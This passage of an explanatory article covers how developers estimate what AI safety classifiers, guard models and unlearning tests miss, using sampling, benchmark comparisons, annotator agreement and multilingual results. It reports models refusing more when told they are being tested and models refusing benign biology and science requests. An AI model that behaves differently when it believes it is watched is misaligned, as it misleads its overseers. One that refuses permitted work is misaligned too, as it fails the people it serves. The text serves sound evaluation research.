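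Developers can learn more from the same amount of reading by using *stratified sampling*, dividing the documents into groups and sampling each group separately. Suppose a second, rougher detector marks 10 million of the passed documents as suspicious, and that this group contains 200,000 of the 300,000 actual misses.

| | Suspicious (10 million) | Rest (990 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual misses | 200,000 | 100,000 |
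| Misses expected in a random sample of 3,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Misses expected when reading 1,500 from each group | 30 | 0.15 |

The simple random sample has a 41% chance of containing no misses. With the stratified sample, developers would probably find about 30, which they could study for a common cause. They could also estimate that the suspicious group contains between 140,000 and 280,000 misses. But they would have read only 1,500 documents from the rest, and even if they found no misses in those, the rest could still contain about two million. Stratified sampling helps find misses where someone suspects them, but it doesn't help rule them out elsewhere.

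In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) used a sample of this kind to measure how often language models disagree about labels. For each category of harm, they took 200 conversations that a production system had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, then reweighted the results to match real traffic, where the base rate for harassment was 0.88%. One disagreement among the unflagged conversations would add about 1 per 1,000 to the estimated disagreement rate. For one pair of models, the estimated rate for harassment was 0.7 per 1,000, so the two models can't have disagreed on any of the unflagged conversations. But finding no disagreements in 1,000 conversations is still consistent with a rate of about 3 per 1,000. The published margin of error, ±0.3, is much narrower because it came from resampling the same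 conversations.

Developers can also estimate how many target documents they miss by comparing two detectors. Suppose one catches 800 target documents, another catches 500, and 400 are in both sets. The larger set contains 80% of the smaller one. If the detectors' errors are independent, the larger set should also contain 80% of the whole target. The target would then have 1,000 documents, and both detectors would miss 100 of them. But if there are another 1,000 target documents in Spanish and neither detector works in Spanish, the estimate will still be 1,000.

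### Tests that share the specification's gaps

A test can leave out the same things as the specification if both come from the same source. For example, the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist reached 98% recall on a test whose targets came from the same collection as the blocklist's terms.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in 13 language settings from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI. A language model extracted rules from these documents, wrote queries that broke the rules, and then rewrote the queries to sound like ordinary professional or official requests. The benchmark also includes replies to the rewritten queries. The researchers trained their guard, BabelGuard-7B, on queries from the same process but kept all the replies for testing.

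| Guard | Average F1, six older benchmarks | Recall, original queries | Recall, rewritten queries | Recall, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.69 | 44% | 4% | 3% |
| PolyGuard | 0.77 | 67% | 21% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.71 | 94% | 72% | 44% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 0.82 | 99% | 97% | 49% |

Qwen3Guard did reasonably well on the older benchmarks but caught almost none of the rewritten queries. Some of the queries it didn't catch aren't misses by its own standard, because some of the rules concern duties of AI developers, such as required monitoring, that general categories of harm don't cover. Only gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard-7B received the relevant rule with each item.

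BabelGuard-7B led gpt-oss-safeguard by 25 percentage points on the rewritten queries but by only five on the replies. The replies were harder for both guards, but BabelGuard's smaller lead on this unfamiliar format suggests that part of its advantage came from training on queries like those in the test. Testing on a format absent from training is therefore more informative than testing on new examples of a familiar one.

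Testing a written definition on examples written independently of it can reveal gaps. Berlin and Swanda tested their definition of harassment on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that they hadn't used to develop it. The first version missed 65% of the harassment in the set. The definition excluded political criticism of public figures, and 17 of the 26 misses were requests to fabricate defamatory content about named politicians. After several rounds of narrow changes, a later version still missed 48%.

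The independence may be only partial. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with queries by 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned the queries into policies, and two other language models wrote the test conversations. The experts could introduce subjects that a model would not have generated, but the wording of the conversations still came from models.

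Minimally edited pairs can show whether a detector reacts to the subject of a query instead of the violation. Zhao and colleagues changed each of their original unsafe queries as little as possible to make it comply with the rule. On these pairs, Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 46% of both the unsafe and the safe queries, so it didn't distinguish between them. On recall alone, it would have looked better than the larger Llama Guard 3 8B, which flagged 34% of the unsafe queries but only 3% of the safe ones. However, pairs can test only the boundaries that their writers have thought of.

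### Do people agree on the target?

Counting misses requires deciding what the target includes, and people often disagree about this. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 items, and they agreed on 85.5%. Zhao and colleagues asked ten people to label each item in a sample from every language setting. Their labels matched the benchmark's own in 81.6% of cases, so a guard that followed the annotators' judgement perfectly would appear to make many errors.

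How much people disagree depends on the category. Berlin and Swanda had annotators and language models apply the same detailed definitions to 392 HarmBench conversations. Three annotators disagreed on 2% of conversations for hate speech, 4% for harassment and 30% for non-violent crime. In about 100 cases like a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free, three of four annotators didn't flag a crime, although the definition explicitly included piracy. Berlin and Swanda think the annotators relied on intuition because the document containing the definitions was too long to keep in mind.

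Given a detailed definition of non-violent crime, three language models from different companies all agreed on 92% of conversations. High agreement doesn't mean that a definition is complete, because models can apply an incomplete one consistently. The hate-speech definition, for instance, didn't cover genocide denial. Models agree less without detailed definitions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the items in BeaverTails, a widely used dataset.

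Published category schemes also differ. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the same conversations using definitions from OpenAI, Llama Guard 3 and two other schemes, along with two of their own. They compared these labels with each other and with the annotators'. For hate speech, any two sets of labels differed on at most 2% of conversations. For non-violent crime, they differed on 21% to 59%, because short definitions leave it unclear whether the category includes copyright infringement, drug manufacturing or hacking. A developer who tests a guard on someone else's benchmark is therefore partly measuring how well the guard's definitions match the benchmark's.

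Studies of guard models usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Guards that flag similar shares of replies can still differ greatly in what they target. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 14% of replies, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%, but each was more sensitive to particular kinds of harm. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard and slightly below 0.5 for the other two pairs. If two guards each flag 15% of replies and kappa is 0.47, they agree on about 86% of replies, but each flags only about 55% of what the other flags. Among the four classifiers in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), kappa was below 0.20 for most pairs.

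Safety benchmarks for AI agents rank models almost independently of each other. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found that overall agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, so their rankings can differ without any of them being wrong, and a model that ranks as safe on one may have gaps that only another would reveal.

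### Coverage across languages

Tests in other languages often reveal coverage gaps, although the cause isn't always the safety training. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave four open models from 2024 the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. A language model sorted the replies into refusals, compliance and unclear output, such as text in the wrong language:

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
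|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Refusals dropped mostly because the models gave unclear output, rather than harmful help. Aya complied with 17% of harmful requests in English and a smaller share in Somali. Dahir also tried 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma gave a helpful reply to 32% of them, and the other models to 2% or fewer, so these models mostly could not answer in Somali at all. A model that learned better Somali without further safety training might become more harmful.

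Guards that apply written policies also do worse in languages with little training data. Abdullahi and colleagues tested guards on 2,307 conversations in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, and on 2,449 in English. They used machine translation and discarded poor results. These are the F1 scores:

| Guard | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
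|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82% | 68% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95% | 81% | 52% |

PolyGuard, which was trained on many languages, was the only model that did no worse after translation, but its score was low throughout. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, translating the policy hurt performance more than translating the conversation. Translation errors may explain part of this, since native speakers checked samples in only four of the ten languages.

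The gaps are much smaller for languages in a guard's training data. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.891 on English prompts and an average of 0.879 across ten Indic languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard trained on 12 languages. On one benchmark, its F1 for prompts ranged from 0.781 in Thai to 0.846 in English. On another, it did slightly better in Vietnamese and Russian, which weren't among the 12, than in English. Its results varied more between benchmarks than between languages. It caught 94% of harmful prompts in one multilingual test and only 56% in another, so a small gap between languages doesn't mean that a guard misses few harmful prompts.

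Spillover can also vary by language. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), models refused 1.5% to 2.8% of harmless prompts in English, and they refused more in the Indic language in all 20 comparisons. *HealMed* (2026) tested medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of 3,600. Newer models can also refuse harmful requests consistently across languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful prompts in every language configuration. But the steering experiments showed that safety and language can overlap inside a model, so developers need to repeat such tests after every intervention.

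### From the test score to the real concern

Even with agreed labels in the right language, a test measures only a stand-in for what developers care about. A developer worried about biological weapons may measure how often a model refuses prompts about biology, but the refusal rate can change even if the danger stays the same. Weidener and colleagues also gave models the same biology prompts in five framings. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of them in the original framing and 86.7% in another. Claude Opus 4.7 refused at least 94% in every framing, including 83% to 100% of the benign prompts, so its high refusal rate doesn't show that it recognised the dangerous ones.

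A test can also hide misses if models detect that they are being tested, because they may then behave differently. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, telling models that they were being tested multiplied the odds that they would refuse a harmful prompt by 2.2 in English and 3.6 in Kannada, compared with a message indicating real use. If a model normally refused 80% of harmful prompts, this would raise its refusal rate to about 90% in English and 94% in Kannada.

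### Can a test restore what a model forgot?

In unlearning, it is especially hard to judge how well a score reflects the underlying concern, because a test can change the model's knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests meant to recover forgotten knowledge may supply some of it themselves. In one earlier study, a model unlearned with RMU answered 29.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. After further training on just five samples from the retain set, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original model's 64.4%. This recovery suggests that the model still had the knowledge, though the further training may have supplied some of it.

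In one experiment, Phi-1.5 was trained on between 100 and 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions made from the TOFU benchmark. The model was released before TOFU and its invented authors existed, so it had never seen the facts needed to answer the remaining questions, but its accuracy on them still rose significantly. The questions apparently contained patterns that helped the model guess, so a similar rise in an unlearned model wouldn't prove that it had remembered anything.

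A prompt can supply information too. Some tests add a specially chosen string of 100 tokens before each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about 1,500 bits. Encoding the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions with four options takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain enough answers to explain the result. Feng and colleagues chose such a string using a model that had memorised the test, and it raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. This proves that a string can carry answers, but not that the strings in earlier tests did, since those researchers hadn't started from a model trained on the answers.

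The results also depended on the form of the answer. With an added string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3%, about chance, when it had to write the answer. In another test, NPO made it somewhat harder to get the right letter from a model but easier to get the answer in words. RMU seemed to make models forget too little in SUITE and too much in WMDP++, which use different kinds of question.

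Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test can add and reporting results for several answer formats. Running the same test on a model that had never learned the target would be a useful control. If that model improved just as much, the answers would be coming from the test rather than from what a model had already learned.

### What records from deployed systems can show

Records from deployed systems cover real requests, but they mostly describe what the safeguards flagged. When the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the outside tester Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the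 tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, and another, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are evidence of spillover in technical fields, and they show how much the flag rate depends on what people ask.

A filter's flag rate isn't enough to work out how many harmful exchanges it misses. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. One filter catches 95 of them and flags 405 harmless exchanges, while another catches five and flags 495 harmless ones. Both have a flag rate of 0.05%, although their recall is 95% and 5% respectively. Cunningham and colleagues report the same 0.05% as the refusal rate of their final system on real traffic.

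Appeals have a similar bias, because users have a reason to appeal when a harmless request is blocked but not when they receive harmful help. Review systems can also leave misses undetected. In Anthropic's two-stage design, for example, correcting the second classifier's errors won't reveal what the first one let through.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, cover misses because the testers know which requests are harmful, but only for the subjects and settings tested. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes a new set of multi-turn conversations on election integrity, which lets the company detect more kinds of misses. The card also reports that the model handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where its instructions include safety guidance, than through the developer interface without that guidance. A result for one product may not hold for another.

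To estimate misses in real use, developers would have to review a random sample of unflagged exchanges. If one in 100,000 of these were a miss, they would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
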